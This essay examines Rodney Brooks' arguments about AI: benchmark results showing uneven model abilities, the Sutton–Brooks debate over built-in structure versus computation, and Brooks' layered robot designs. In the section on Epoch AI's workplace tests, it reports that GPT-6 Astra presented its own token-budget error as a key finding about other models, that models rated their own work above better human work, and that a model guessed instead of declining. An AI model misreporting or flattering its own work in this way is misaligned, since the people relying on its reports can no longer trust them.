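Success in mathematics would suggest that language models do more than produce plausible text, because a proof that merely sounds right is worthless. On the launch page *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI reports that the model scored 98 percent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a collection of very difficult problems, and that it has already helped to solve problems that had long been open.

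*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) cites two results in mathematics. In the first, researchers used AI to make progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, and a computer verified the work. The second is a reported formalisation of the generalised Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture that bears on how prime numbers are distributed, in Lean, a language for writing proofs so that a computer can check every step. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 also solved two open problems in theoretical physics.

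If the claim that language models cannot reason is about what they can do, these results refute it. Brooks could still say that what happens inside a model is unlike human reasoning, and he may be right. But he also had a practical objection, writing that calling what models do "reasoning" leads to gross failures in predicting how well they will work. In mathematics, anyone who took his advice and assumed that models couldn't reason would have made a worse prediction than someone who assumed they could.

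Solving an open problem still doesn't prove that an AI has general research ability. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, tested whether AI agents could invent a method for training language models that worked as well as one in a recent paper. The agents had never seen the paper, whose method has a model learn from its own earlier mistakes. They ran experiments using thousands of dollars' worth of computing time, and the best agent achieved 15 percent of the paper's improvement. This was a single comparison, and few human researchers could match a given paper's gains on demand. But the result shows that the same sort of model can do much better at one kind of research than at another.

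### Real work at Epoch AI

Epoch AI has also tested models on tasks that its employees do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). It marked the results by the standards it would apply to an employee. A score of 100 percent would mean that Epoch AI could hand the task over to a model. The best models in October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65 percent.

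The models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on tasks that called for judgement. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra had to evaluate other models but gave them too few tokens, so 22 percent of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about those models' abilities. Fable 5.1 was given many examples of Epoch AI's graphic style but produced a chart too cluttered to be of much use.

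Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, repeated the exercise in November with six models, including newer versions of both leaders. None met the employee standard on any task, but two Claude models did as well as a contractor at analysing a data centre. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points more, although the two are roughly level on Epoch AI's capabilities index. The models also ranked their own output above better work by people.

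That 17-point gap is good evidence for Brooks' argument, because anyone who went by the index would have expected the two models to be about equally useful.

The finding that no model passed is less impressive than it sounds, because Epoch AI had removed a basic chart-making task once Fable 5.1 could do it acceptably most of the time. A test that drops tasks once a model can do them will contain only tasks that models fail. On the other hand, a model that scores 65 percent is not necessarily two-thirds of the way to replacing an employee. Hong and her colleagues warn that the marks may have come from the easier requirements, and a person still has to find and fix every mistake.

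These results fit Brooks' more cautious statements about jobs. In a passage that Wladawsky-Berger quotes, Brooks denied that coding was about to disappear as a job or that AI programs were about to replace scientists. A job involves different tasks, and a model that does some of them very well may be unable to do the rest.

### Easy questions, pictures and guesses

*Humanity's First Exam* tests models on questions that people find easy. One asks how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. Kelly and colleagues started from questions that some model had already got wrong and built a family of four similar questions around each, 544 in all. They tested 18 models on the full set.

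The top five models answered between 96 and 98 percent correctly on a single try. They averaged 85.8 percent on a stricter measure, which gave credit for a family only if the model was right consistently across repeated tries and all the variations. The gap between what a model got right at least once and what it got right consistently ranged from 7.6 percentage points for the most reliable model to 80.1 for the least reliable.

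For the best models, most of the drop is simple arithmetic. If a model has a 97 percent chance of getting each question right, and its errors are independent, its chance of getting four right is

0.97⁴ ≈ 0.885

or about 88.5 percent. That doesn't make it harmless. At the same rate, a job with 50 steps would go entirely right only about 22 percent of the time, unless something caught the mistakes along the way. The test does exaggerate how often models fail at easy things in general, because it began with their known failures.

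Errors in visual perception accounted for 73 percent of the wrong answers, and giving the models more time to reason helped much less with pictures than with text. Other tests have found the same weakness. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) classified the causes of 8,573 failures by 24 models on 522 visual tasks. Perception errors, such as misjudging scale or which way something was facing, accounted for 53 percent. Failures to infer what a picture implied accounted for 41 percent, and errors in abstract reasoning for only 5 percent. When at least five models failed a task, typically 80 percent of them failed for the same reason, so asking a second model would often not reveal the first one's mistake.

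*TuringSpace* (2026) tested models on interactive CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to tell people from programs. Of 380 failures by three of the strongest models, it traced 152 to misjudged depth or position in space and only 12 to bad planning. When asked to rank glasses by how much water they held, for example, one model put the nearest glass first because it looked largest. The sorting method checked for misread pictures first, so an attempt that went wrong in several ways could end up in that category, but the difference is too large for this to explain fully. Brooks' 2015 complaint that an image labeller had little idea of where things were still partly holds.

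Even within vision, being good at one task doesn't reliably predict being good at another. *HumanSightBench* (2026) compared models on 21 visual abilities. GPT-6 Astra came first outright in 11 and tied for first in three, but it did worse than Qwen-3.8-Max at perceiving colour.

Models also differ in how often they make things up. The testing firm Artificial Analysis asks them factual questions on a broad range of topics and looks at those they fail to answer correctly. Its hallucination rate is the share of these on which the model guessed instead of admitting that it did not know. The firm's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) puts the rate at 59 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55 percent for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol.

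The 59 percent is the share of the questions Astra failed to answer correctly on which it gave a wrong answer rather than declining, not the share of all its answers that are false. A model that answered 60 out of 100 questions correctly and guessed wrongly on 59 percent of the other 40 would give about 24 wrong answers and decline to answer 16 times. Only Claude Fable 5.2 answered more of the questions correctly than Astra. A model can answer many questions correctly and still be bad at declining the ones it would get wrong, which is close to what Brooks means by something that sounds like an answer.

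But language models have this fault to different degrees. In October the firm had measured a rate of just 4 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Argon also works by predicting words, so word prediction can't fully explain Astra's guessing.

### The same error in reverse

If a machine's success at a hard task is weak evidence about its other abilities, its failure at an easy task should be equally weak evidence. An adult who could not count coffee mugs would be unlikely to prove a theorem, so people who see a chatbot miscount them tend to conclude that its mathematics is a trick. They are judging the chatbot as the customer judged the hardware-store employee, and Brooks' second premise rules out this inference as much as it rules out being too impressed by a success.

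Brooks does not always respect this. He cites library functions and legal precedents that language models invented as evidence that the models are not what they seem, and he has called the competence of AI systems "very narrow". His main reason is that the models work by producing likely next words. But models that work this way have produced both the fake precedents and the proofs, so knowing the mechanism is not enough to predict which to expect.

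Many researchers now call the abilities of AI "jagged", meaning that they include some very hard tasks and leave out some that look trivial. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) applies the word to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as being as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that a person can do with a computer. That excludes physical work and most complete jobs. Mollick finds that Fable 5.2 almost meets this definition, with important gaps that are no longer about simple errors or hallucinations. This may be a fair description of one model used by an expert, but it is too generous for the leading models as a group, given their trouble with pictures and Astra's guessing.

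Both inferences are equally bad, but their consequences differ. A mathematician who wants a proof needs only one success, and can discard a hundred failures if a computer checks the attempts. A company that wants to leave an AI system alone with its customers' accounts has to worry about rare failures, and can learn almost nothing about them from the system's greatest successes. A foolish mistake is therefore weak evidence about the most a model can do, but much stronger evidence about whether to leave it unsupervised. Brooks usually writes about products that have to work every time, while those who call him a pessimist are often thinking of the best results.

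*Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes a model that solves extremely hard problems but has great difficulty working out what its user wanted. Mowshowitz, who takes seriously the prospect of AI automating AI research, finds the model highly useful when the user can arrange things so that it needs no wisdom, which Brooks would call boxing it in.

Brooks is still right that people should not infer a machine's general ability from a single feat, as they might with a person. But that argument never supported his conclusion that language models have little ability beyond their fluency, and the conclusion was wrong. The argument applies equally to new claims about robots. GPT-6.2 Astra scores 79 on an early Artificial Analysis test of how well language models understand, plan and act in the real world, ahead of Fable 5.2 on 75. Inferring from that score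 that GPT-6.2 Astra could control a robot's fingers would be the error Brooks described in 2017.

The alternative is to test AI on the job itself. Epoch AI now uses AI for part of its chart-making because most of the basic charts its staff made with Fable 5.1 were good enough on the first attempt.

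## Built-in structure against more computation

Engineers can improve an AI system by building in more of what people already know about the task, or by letting it learn this from data, which takes more computation. Brooks and Rich Sutton argued over this choice in two short blog posts in March 2019. If progress comes almost entirely from more computation, it should continue for as long as computation keeps growing. Brooks thinks every success has also needed clever human design, in which case progress will depend on somebody finding the right design for each new kind of problem.

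### The Bitter Lesson

Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, drew his thesis from 70 years of AI research. His argument has four steps:

1. Computation keeps getting exponentially cheaper, but most researchers work as if they will never have more of it than they have now.
2. With a fixed amount of computation, adding human knowledge is one of the only ways to improve a system. It always helps at first, and researchers find it satisfying.
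3. The gains then level off, and the added knowledge complicates the system in ways that make it harder to use more computation.
4. A general method that can use more computation eventually overtakes it. The two that seem to scale without limit are learning and search, which means trying out a great many possibilities.

In chess, Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 by searching huge numbers of positions, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to program human understanding of the game. Twenty years later, Go programs also succeeded through large-scale search, combined with learning from games against themselves. In a speech recognition competition in the 1970s, statistical programs beat programs given knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract. Early vision researchers programmed computers to look for edges and simple solid shapes. Sutton wrote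 that researchers had since discarded these methods, and that modern networks get far better results with little built in beyond convolution and "certain kinds of invariances".

Chess supports Sutton's argument less clearly than he suggested. The physicist Michael Nielsen points out that Deep Blue examined roughly 200 million positions a second but evaluated them using about 8,000 features, many of which came from chess expertise. One feature gave a rook about half the usual credit for an open column if the pawn in its way could capture an enemy pawn. DeepMind's AlphaZero later learned chess from the rules alone, without such features, which supports Sutton. But Nielsen guesses that AlphaZero's method would have lost badly to Deep Blue on the computers of 1997. Sutton's claim that general methods are "ultimately" the most effective leaves out how long that takes, which a forecaster needs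 to know.

KDnuggets' *Compute Goes Brrr* (2020) argues that computation alone can't explain the progress of game-playing programs. DeepMind's successive programs, from AlphaGo to MuZero, mastered more games while using less computation. Stockfish, a conventional chess program, examined hundreds of times as many positions per move as the DeepMind program that beat it. But each DeepMind program also contained less human knowledge of the games than the one before, and Sutton's thesis is mainly about that. Breunig (2025), in *Does the Bitter Lesson Have Limits?*, adds that Stockfish, the top program since 2020, now combines its highly refined search with a neural network, so it isn't simply a general method with more computation either.

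### A Better Lesson

Brooks replied in *A Better Lesson*, six days after Sutton's post, that the successes had all required substantial human ingenuity, which Sutton had failed to count. His first example was convolution, the design behind the image-labelling networks of the time. Engineers had used it to build in the fact that an object can appear anywhere in a picture. Brooks predicted that making a network learn this would increase the computation needed for learning "by many orders of magnitude".

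He also thought engineers had built in too little. People have colour constancy, which means they see an object as the same colour in sunlight and in shade. Image networks lacked it, and Brooks blamed this for a well-known case in which a network mistook a stop sign with tape on it for a 45 mph speed limit sign. He wrote that no person would make this mistake, because stop signs are red and speed limit signs are white. But his 2025 essay on dexterity lists colour constancy among the things researchers had to stop building in before image labelling could succeed. He could reply that the networks succeeded overall and still have this weakness, but his later account makes it harder to argue that engineers should have built in colour constancy by hand.

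Brooks next objected that people have to design a network and its training for each problem. *Reflections On The Bitter Lesson* (Beren, 2020) supports him. No amount of computation then available would have let the plain layered networks of the 1990s label a large collection of photographs, and older language networks did far worse than transformers even with much more computation and data. Sutton can accept most of this, because he wanted researchers to build in general methods of discovery and leave out what people have already discovered. The transformer fits that description fairly well.

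Sutton told researchers to stop building in "simple ways to think about space, objects, multiple agents, or symmetries". Convolution builds in a symmetry of space, so presenting convolutional networks as an example of his lesson contradicts that advice.

People collect and label the training examples, and Brooks considered this "just as much building knowledge in" as programming it directly. He added that a person may need only a handful of examples where a network needs billions.

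Brooks also replied that only large companies could afford to train many of the new networks, that chips were improving more slowly, and that a self-driving car needed about 2,500 watts for computing, while a human brain runs on 20. A reader objected in a comment that people take about 10,000 hours to master a skill, while networks train in hours or days. At 20 watts, 10,000 hours comes to 200 kilowatt-hours, which a 2,500-watt computer uses in 80 hours. Brooks answered that becoming an expert takes 10,000 hours, but children learn many concepts in seconds. KDnuggets gives an example less favorable to computers, OpenAI's program for the video game Dota 2, which used about 1.1 gigawatt-hours in training, roughly 14 times what a 100-watt human body uses in 90 years.

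Brooks was right that training would become too expensive for universities, and partly right about chips. Epoch AI's estimates that training computation grows fivefold a year and training costs 3.5-fold imply that a dollar buys about 1.4 times as much computation each year. Most of the growth has therefore come from higher spending rather than from the falling price of computation, which Sutton called the ultimate reason for his lesson. But companies have kept increasing that spending in the seven years since Brooks called it unsustainable.

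Brooks' worry that each new machine-learning problem would need its own special-purpose chips has held up less well. Developers have adopted the transformer for one kind of problem after another, so the same chips serve them all. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) notes that recent chips have increased the transformer's advantage over convolution in vision.

### What engineers build in before learning begins

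Brooks' 2025 essay makes the argument at greater length. He begins by conceding to Sutton that leaving as much as possible to learning was critical in speech and vision. Speech researchers had to give up explicit models of phonemes, the basic sounds of a language, and vision researchers had to give up programs for finding lines and shading. But he denies that these systems learn everything from raw input to final output. He argues that learning worked in speech, images and language because engineers first shaped the signal with a front end suited to the problem. His wider purpose is to show that touch has no such front end.

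A typical speech recognition system measures the signal from a microphone 16,000 times a second. It boosts the high frequencies, which help to distinguish consonants, and cuts the signal into overlapping frames of about 25 milliseconds, or 400 measurements each. It then uses a Fourier transform to calculate how much energy each frame has at each frequency, adds up the energy within a few dozen frequency bands, and takes the logarithm of each total.

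The bands usually follow the mel scale, which reflects how people hear differences in pitch. A common formula for it is

*m* = 2595 × log₁₀(1 + *f*/700)

where *f* is the frequency in hertz and *m* is the position on the scale. Going from 100 to 200 hertz covers about 133 mels, but going from 4,000 to 4,100 hertz covers only 24. The bands are therefore narrow at low frequencies, where people notice small differences, and wide at high ones. Learning starts from the energy in these bands, so the network never receives the sound wave itself. Brooks traces much of this processing to telephone engineers, who had worked out how much of a voice signal they could discard before listeners stopped understanding it.

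For images, a camera delivers its pixels one after another, and software puts them back into a grid so that neighbours are next to each other again. A convolutional network then applies a small grid of weights, often 3 by 3, at every position in the picture:

*y*(*i*, *j*) = Σ *w*(*a*, *b*) × *x*(*i* + *a*, *j* + *b*)

Here *x* is the brightness of a pixel, *w* is a weight, and the sum covers the nine positions (*a*, *b*) in the grid. The result, *y*, is high wherever the picture matches the pattern in the weights. Because the weights are the same everywhere, a network that learns to detect a cat's ear in one corner of the picture can detect it anywhere else.

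Convolution builds in the assumptions that nearby pixels are more closely related than distant ones and that the same pattern can appear anywhere in an image. These assumptions greatly reduce how much the network has to learn. For a black-and-white image 224 pixels square, a layer connecting each of the 50,176 pixels to each of 50,176 outputs would need about 2.5 billion weights, while a single 3-by-3 convolution needs nine.

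A commenter on Hacker News replied to Brooks that an array of pixels is not much preprocessing, since it is roughly what the image sensor recorded, and that hand-designed features were preprocessing but proved a dead end. That is a fair answer about the grid, but not about convolution, which is the stronger part of Brooks' case. Brooks exaggerates, though, when he calls convolution "very detailed replication" of parts of the brain. Kunihiko Fukushima did take the idea from studies of the visual cortex in cats and monkeys, but engineers build in only the two assumptions, and training sets the weights.

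A language model's front end is its tokenizer, a program that divides text into tokens. Before training GPT-2, OpenAI chose the tokens with a procedure that started with the 256 possible values of a byte, the unit in which computers store text. The procedure found the pair of units that most often occurred side by side in a large sample of text, merged them into a new unit, and repeated this 50,000 times. For example, merging *t* with *h* gives *th*, and a later merge with *e* gives *the*. With an end-of-text marker, this made 50,257 tokens. The engineers also added a rule that stopped the procedure from merging letters with punctuation.

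The model then converts each token into a list of numbers called its embedding, which is 12,288 numbers long in GPT-3. Tokens that play similar roles in text end up with similar numbers, at least in some respects. Brooks says developers produce these embeddings in a separate "pre-real-training" exercise, based on which tokens can replace one another in similar contexts.

That reasonably describes word2vec, a 2013 Google method whose ready-made embeddings many older systems used, but it is wrong about GPT models. Their embeddings start as random numbers, and backpropagation adjusts them together with all the other weights to reduce errors in predicting the next token. Only the tokenizer is made in a separate stage. The mistake weakens Brooks' argument, because engineers used to prepare embeddings in advance and models now learn them through end-to-end training.

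Brooks also says all three front ends simulate parts of human physiology. The mel scale is connected to hearing and convolution is more loosely connected to sight, but a table of common letter sequences has no connection to human physiology.

### Taking the structure out

If Brooks is right that these front ends made learning possible, systems without them should fail or need far more computation. Researchers have tried removing them in all three fields.

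In *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) replaced convolution with a standard transformer. They cut each picture into squares of 16 by 16 pixels, converted each square into a list of numbers, and fed these lists to the transformer like words in a sentence. A picture 224 pixels square becomes 196 "words". The model starts with no information about which squares are next to each other and learns this from the training pictures.

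The vision transformer scored a few percentage points below convolutional networks of similar size when trained on 1.3 million pictures, but equalled or beat them when trained on 14 million to 300 million. On ImageNet, the standard test of image labelling, one version scored 87.8 percent, against 87.5 for a leading convolutional network trained on the same 303 million pictures, and took less than a tenth of the computing time to train. Some of that saving may have come from other differences in the training. In a controlled comparison, the transformers needed about a quarter to half as much computation as convolutional networks to reach the same accuracy.

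Brooks had predicted that training would take many orders of magnitude more computation, but it took less. The transformer did need many more images to catch up, which fits his point that a model with less built-in knowledge needs more data.

The networks also appear to learn part of what engineers had built in. *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?* (2021) found that the early layers of a vision transformer still need local information, and that training on very large datasets helps them learn to use it. This matches Sutton's recommendation to build in a method that can discover the structure rather than the structure itself.

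Sutton's third step, that built-in knowledge eventually holds a system back, has less support in vision. Vision networks can work without built-in convolution, but keeping it has done little harm. *A ConvNet for the 2020s* (2022) compared updated convolutional networks with vision transformers of equal size. On ImageNet, the small, medium and large convolutional networks scored 79.7, 82.0 and 82.6 percent, and the transformers scored 79.8, 81.8 and 82.6 percent. *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale* (2023) found the same with much larger training runs when both kinds of network had similar computing budgets.

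The vision transformer still has some built-in structure. It cuts a picture into squares, on the assumption that the pixels in each square belong together, and processes every square with the same weights. In *An Image is Worth More Than 16x16 Patches*, Nguyen, Assran and colleagues (2024) removed that assumption by treating each pixel as a separate token, and accuracy improved. On 32-by-32-pixel pictures, a small model scored 86.4 percent with single pixels, compared with 83.7 percent with 2-by-2 squares.

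The amount of computation required is a serious obstacle for larger pictures. A 224-by-224 picture has 50,176 pixels, so treating each pixel as a token produces 256 times as many tokens as dividing the picture into 16-by-16 squares. A transformer compares every token with every other, so that part of the calculation grows by a factor of 256², or about 65,000. Brooks' prediction about computation holds here. Nguyen and colleagues also kept the shared weights, and they concluded that removing both kinds of structure was not yet feasible.

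In 2020, OpenAI's image-GPT had already dropped almost all the usual built-in assumptions about images. It learned to predict pictures pixel by pixel and relied on its great size to make up for the missing structure. Dosovitskiy and colleagues give its best ImageNet score as 72 percent, well below their own. *On the Bias Against Inductive Biases* (2021) studied much smaller versions of image-GPT because its researchers could not afford to train larger ones, a problem Brooks had warned about in 2019.

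Speech systems can also do without the frequency analysis into mel bands. Facebook's wav2vec 2.0 (2020) takes the sound wave directly. After training on 53,000 hours of untranscribed recordings, it needed only ten minutes of transcribed speech to reach a word error rate of 4.8 percent on clear recordings. But its first layers are convolutional, and its designers had each output cover 25 milliseconds of sound, the usual length of a frame in older systems. OpenAI kept the mel bands in Whisper (2022), and they did not become a handicap even with 680,000 hours of transcribed recordings to train on.

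Language models can also work without a fixed tokenizer. Google's ByT5 (2021) reads text one byte at a time. It was competitive with a similar token-based model and handled misspellings better, but it ran more slowly because a sentence contains several times as many bytes as tokens. Meta's Byte Latent Transformer (2024) reduced the extra computation by grouping bytes into longer stretches wherever the next byte was easy to predict. At sizes up to 8 billion parameters, it matched token-based models trained with the same amount of computation. It has no fixed list of tokens, but it still needs a second, smaller model to decide where each group should end.

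### Some structure, or more structure

These experiments strongly support the claim that successful systems always contain some human design, and nobody has built a competitive system without any. But Sutton never denied this, and it is little help to an engineer deciding what to do next.

To correct Sutton, Brooks needs the stronger claim that adding more hand-built structure makes systems better. The evidence is mostly against this where data and computation are plentiful. Over the past few decades, engineers have replaced phoneme models, edge finders, hand-designed image features and ready-made embeddings with learning, and performance has improved. The built-in structure that remains is mostly very general, such as the assumption that nearby things are related. Brooks also suggested that the particular front ends of 2019 were essential, but researchers have since replaced each of them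 without losing accuracy.

More structure helps when data is scarce, as it was for the vision transformer trained on 1.3 million pictures. It also helps when people know something exactly. Nielsen quotes the physicist Kyle Cranmer as saying that some particle physics problems are nearly hopeless for ordinary deep learning but become workable once researchers build in the relevant symmetries. Danilo Rezende of DeepMind suggested that Sutton's lesson applies more in fields where human knowledge is weak or hard to express mathematically.

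A reader of Brooks' 2019 post suggested testing built-in knowledge by whether it rules out wrong solutions without ruling out right ones. The assumption that an object can appear anywhere in a picture very nearly passes this test, so convolution remains an option. A fixed inventory of speech sounds fails because people run sounds together and different speakers pronounce them differently.

In *The Wrong Classroom* (2019), the data scientist Katherine Bailey argued that the dispute was partly about different goals. Bailey wrote that researchers took up chess because they believed a machine could master it only by playing as people do. When programs won by search instead, one side celebrated the victory and the other complained that it revealed nothing about intelligence, and each was right given its own goal. This is persuasive for chess, but it does not help Brooks much with speech and images,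 where, as Bailey says, recognising the words or objects is the goal itself.

### Sutton's doubts about language models

Sutton disagrees with the many developers who treat *The Bitter Lesson* as a justification for building ever larger language models. In an interview that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published as *Richard Sutton* in September 2025, he said language models are clearly a way of using massive computation, but "also a way of putting in lots of human knowledge". He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake language models, which would repeat the pattern he described, with language models on the losing side.

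The ICLR blog post *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs* develops the same worry. A chess program can generate unlimited data by playing against itself, but people have to write the text a language model learns from. The post concludes that scaling has made AI more dependent on human knowledge, which is close to what Brooks wrote about data in 2019.

Both arguments use "built-in knowledge" more broadly than Sutton did. His essay was about researchers who programmed their own understanding of a task into a system. The people who wrote most of the internet's text were not designing AI systems, and a developer can train on that text without a theory of grammar or chemistry. The arguments apply better to examples that companies pay experts to write for training, because someone has to decide in advance what the model should learn.

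Patel asked why developers could not start with a language model and then let it learn from experience. Sutton replied that this is possible in principle, but that in practice researchers who start with human knowledge become locked into it and lose to methods that scale better. Andrew Trask answers in *The Bitter Lesson's Bitter Lesson* that discarding everything people have already learned would itself require an enormous amount of computing.

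The results so far favour Patel and Trask. Developers have added reinforcement learning to models that first learned from human text, and such models now solve open problems in mathematics. Sutton had set mathematics aside in the interview because a proof gives the system a clear goal, while facts about the physical world have to come from observation. His doubts may still prove right for other kinds of work. But his account of the history suggests that starting from human knowledge would hold language models back, and in mathematics it has not.

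In the 2026 Sequoia Capital podcast *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton called language models both a positive and a negative example of his lesson. They improved enormously with computation, but he thinks the limited supply of human text will eventually hold them back. He also denied that his lesson makes ingenuity unnecessary. "You need fancy algorithms," he said, as long as they scale with computation. He had gone further with Patel, saying that when today's networks successfully apply what they have learned to new situations, it is because "humans did it", by adjusting the networks until they succeeded. Brooks had made much the same point in his third objection.

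Gary Marcus, in *Game over for pure LLMs*, welcomed Sutton as another big name who had turned against language models. But Sutton and Brooks still disagree about the remedy. Brooks wants engineers to think harder about what they give a system before it starts to learn, while Sutton wants systems that depend less on people and never stop learning. Sutton has since founded a company, Oak Lab, with his former student Khurram Javed. According to The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agents*, he now calls deep learning methods "weak and inefficient" and says they need "fundamentally new ideas". Oak Lab hopes to eventually build a trillion-parameter agent that can learn and plan as events unfold while using only 20 watts, the figure Brooks gave for the human brain in his 2019 reply to Sutton.

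## Situatedness and embodiment

Brooks formed most of his views on bodies and intelligence long before deep learning took off. He began building mobile robots at MIT in late 1984, when most AI researchers treated intelligence as reasoning and expected to add perception and movement later. In a series of papers between 1986 and 1991, he argued that they should instead start with simple robots that could cope with an ordinary office full of people. His criticisms of today's humanoid robots reuse many of the same ideas.

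### Robots that planned before they moved

The best-known robot of the older kind was Shakey, which researchers at SRI in California built in the late 1960s. In *Intelligence Without Reason*, Brooks (1991) divides Shakey's method into four stages: sense, model, plan and act. The robot used its sensors to build a two- or three-dimensional model of its surroundings. A planning program then worked out a path through the model without further sensing, and the robot tried to follow it.

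Shakey and its successors worked in specially prepared surroundings and used the most powerful computers available, which were too big for the robots to carry. They were still very slow, and spent most of their computing time perceiving the world and building a model of it. Almost nothing around them moved, though one of Shakey's experimenters, the "gremlin", would secretly shift a block, usually only once in a run of many hours. Stanford's Cart failed because shadows moved with the sun and confused its estimate of its own position. Researchers had assumed they could move on to changing surroundings once they had dealt with fixed ones, but according to Brooks, nobody ever extended these early robots that far.

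He also objected that a model has to leave things out, and that what it can safely omit depends on the task. In a standard AI puzzle of the time, a monkey must work out how to reach some bananas, and the program receives a description of the boxes, the bananas and what is above what. In *Elephants Don't Play Chess*, Brooks (1990) pointed out that deciding whether the bananas are rotten might need a quite different description. Whoever chose the puzzle's description had therefore already done part of the thinking. He made much the same complaint about machine learning in his 2019 reply to Sutton.

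### Subsumption, layer by layer

Brooks' alternative was the subsumption architecture. The older robots had separate parts for perception, modelling and planning, and no single part could make the robot do anything. Brooks divided the program into layers that each link sensing to action. Engineers get the lowest layer working on a real robot, then add another on top without changing the first.

His first robot of this kind was Allen, which had sonar sensors to measure distances and an odometer. Brooks describes three layers.

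The lowest layer kept Allen from hitting things. It treated each sonar echo as a push away from the object that caused it, and made the push weaker with the square of the distance:

total push = −Σ **u**ᵢ / *d*ᵢ²

Here *d*ᵢ is the distance to object *i*, **u**ᵢ is an arrow of length 1 pointing towards it, and the minus sign makes the push point away from the object. With one object a metre in front and another two metres behind, the pushes are 1 backwards and 0.25 forwards, so the total is 0.75 backwards. If the total was large enough, Allen moved in that direction. A separate reflex stopped Allen when it was moving forward and something was right in front of it. With only this layer running, Allen would sit in the middle of a room until somebody approached, then scurry away.

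The second layer made Allen wander. About every ten seconds it generated a random heading, added the push from nearby obstacles and sent the result onward in place of the first layer's output. Allen could wander without bumping into things because the combined heading still took obstacles into account and the stopping reflex still worked.

The third layer used the sonar to find distant places and steer Allen towards them. Its heading replaced the random one, but the program still added the push from obstacles, so Allen often went somewhat off course. The third layer couldn't control this directly, so it had to track where Allen had actually gone from the movement of the wheels and send a corrected heading.

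A higher layer overrides a lower one by tapping into one of its connections and either blocking the messages there or substituting its own. In the version Brooks described in 1990, each override lasted for two ticks of a clock that ticked every 0.04 seconds on most of the robots. A higher layer therefore had to keep sending messages to maintain an override. If it stopped, the lower layer regained control within a tenth of a second.

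Allen's program ran on a separate computer, as Shakey's had, so the robot was less independent than this description suggests. Later robots carried their own computers and needed very little computing power. Tom and Jerry, two toy cars that chased moving objects without hitting them, each ran three layers on one chip with 256 logic gates. Brooks had got lifelike behaviour from almost no computation, which helps explain why he is unimpressed when companies propose to get it from enormous amounts.

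### "The world is its own best model"

The slogan in Brooks' papers is that the world is its own best model. The world is always up to date and contains every detail, so a robot that looks at the right things often enough has less need to store a description of it. His clearest example is Herbert, a robot that Jonathan Connell programmed to wander the laboratory's offices and collect empty soda cans.

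The parts of Herbert's program did not communicate with one another, and Herbert stored nothing for longer than three seconds. One part found a can with a laser and drove the robot until its arm was in front of the can. The part that controlled the arm started searching for a can whenever the wheels had stopped turning. The hand closed whenever something interrupted an infrared beam between its fingers, so a person could hand Herbert a can. Herbert returned by following rules such as turning left after going south through a door, and it chose between the outward and return rules by checking how far apart its fingers were.

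Brooks reports that Herbert picked up cans more than 100 times and navigated reliably for many hours. But he describes only one run in which it did the whole job, and its chips worked loose about every 15 minutes. Herbert is therefore good evidence that behaviour can look purposeful without a map or a plan, but weaker evidence that engineers can build dependable machines this way.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, argued in 2008 that subsumption was mostly a list of things to avoid, such as a central model, central planning and a fixed order for the program's steps. He compared Brooks to a wagon-maker whose wooden wagons keep catching fire and who decides to build the next one out of "nonwood", which rules out one material without specifying which to use instead. Similarly, a programmer who gives up central planning still has to make dozens of separate reflexes produce sensible behaviour.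 Yudkowsky contrasted this with Stanley, the Stanford car that won a 2005 race for driverless vehicles. Sebastian Thrun's team had combined the car's many sensor readings as probabilities, which gives a programmer a way to handle disagreements between sensors.

This criticism is unfair to the architecture. Brooks specified the layers, the connections and the rules for overriding in enough detail for other people to build robots with them, and Yudkowsky believed that the Roomba used it. But Yudkowsky was right about how much work it left to the programmer. Brooks' own 1990 list of unsolved problems included how to combine more than about a dozen behaviours and how to construct new ones automatically. Most robot developers now use machine learning to construct new behaviours.

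### What reflexes leave out

In *Today the earwig, tomorrow man*, the cognitive scientist David Kirsh (1991) accepted that robots like Brooks' could do more than most researchers expected, but questioned how far the approach could go. He read Brooks as claiming that 97 percent of human activity needs no concepts. Kirsh used "concept" to mean the ability to recognise what different things have in common and to use that knowledge in new combinations. Someone with the concept of red understands that apples and paint can both be red, and can imagine a red version of something they have only seen in blue.

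Kirsh agreed that some tasks need only perception. A person doing a jigsaw can look for a piece that seems to fit and try it, and a correctly placed piece never makes a later one impossible to place. But he listed five kinds of activity in which what people can see in front of them does not determine what they should do:

- dealing with other people, whose behaviour they have to predict;
- preparing for events beyond the range of their senses;
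- taking a view other than their own, for example to follow a recipe or accept advice;
- solving problems, such as how many sheets of paper a parcel needs;
- creative activities, including much of language and music.

Even making tea involves several of these. Reflexes might be enough to pour and stir, but the person making it also has to know how many guests there are, set out enough cups, and stack the tray so it stays steady on the way to the parlour.

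Brooks complained that critics had misread him as rejecting every kind of internal representation. He allowed partial models made for a particular task, and gave the example of Toto, a robot built by Maja Matarić in his laboratory. Toto mapped an office as it followed the walls, and each landmark on the map was a small running program connected to its neighbours. This let Toto plan a route without a central planner. When somebody chose a destination, a signal spread from that landmark through the connections, and the program for Toto's current position used the signal to set the robot's direction.

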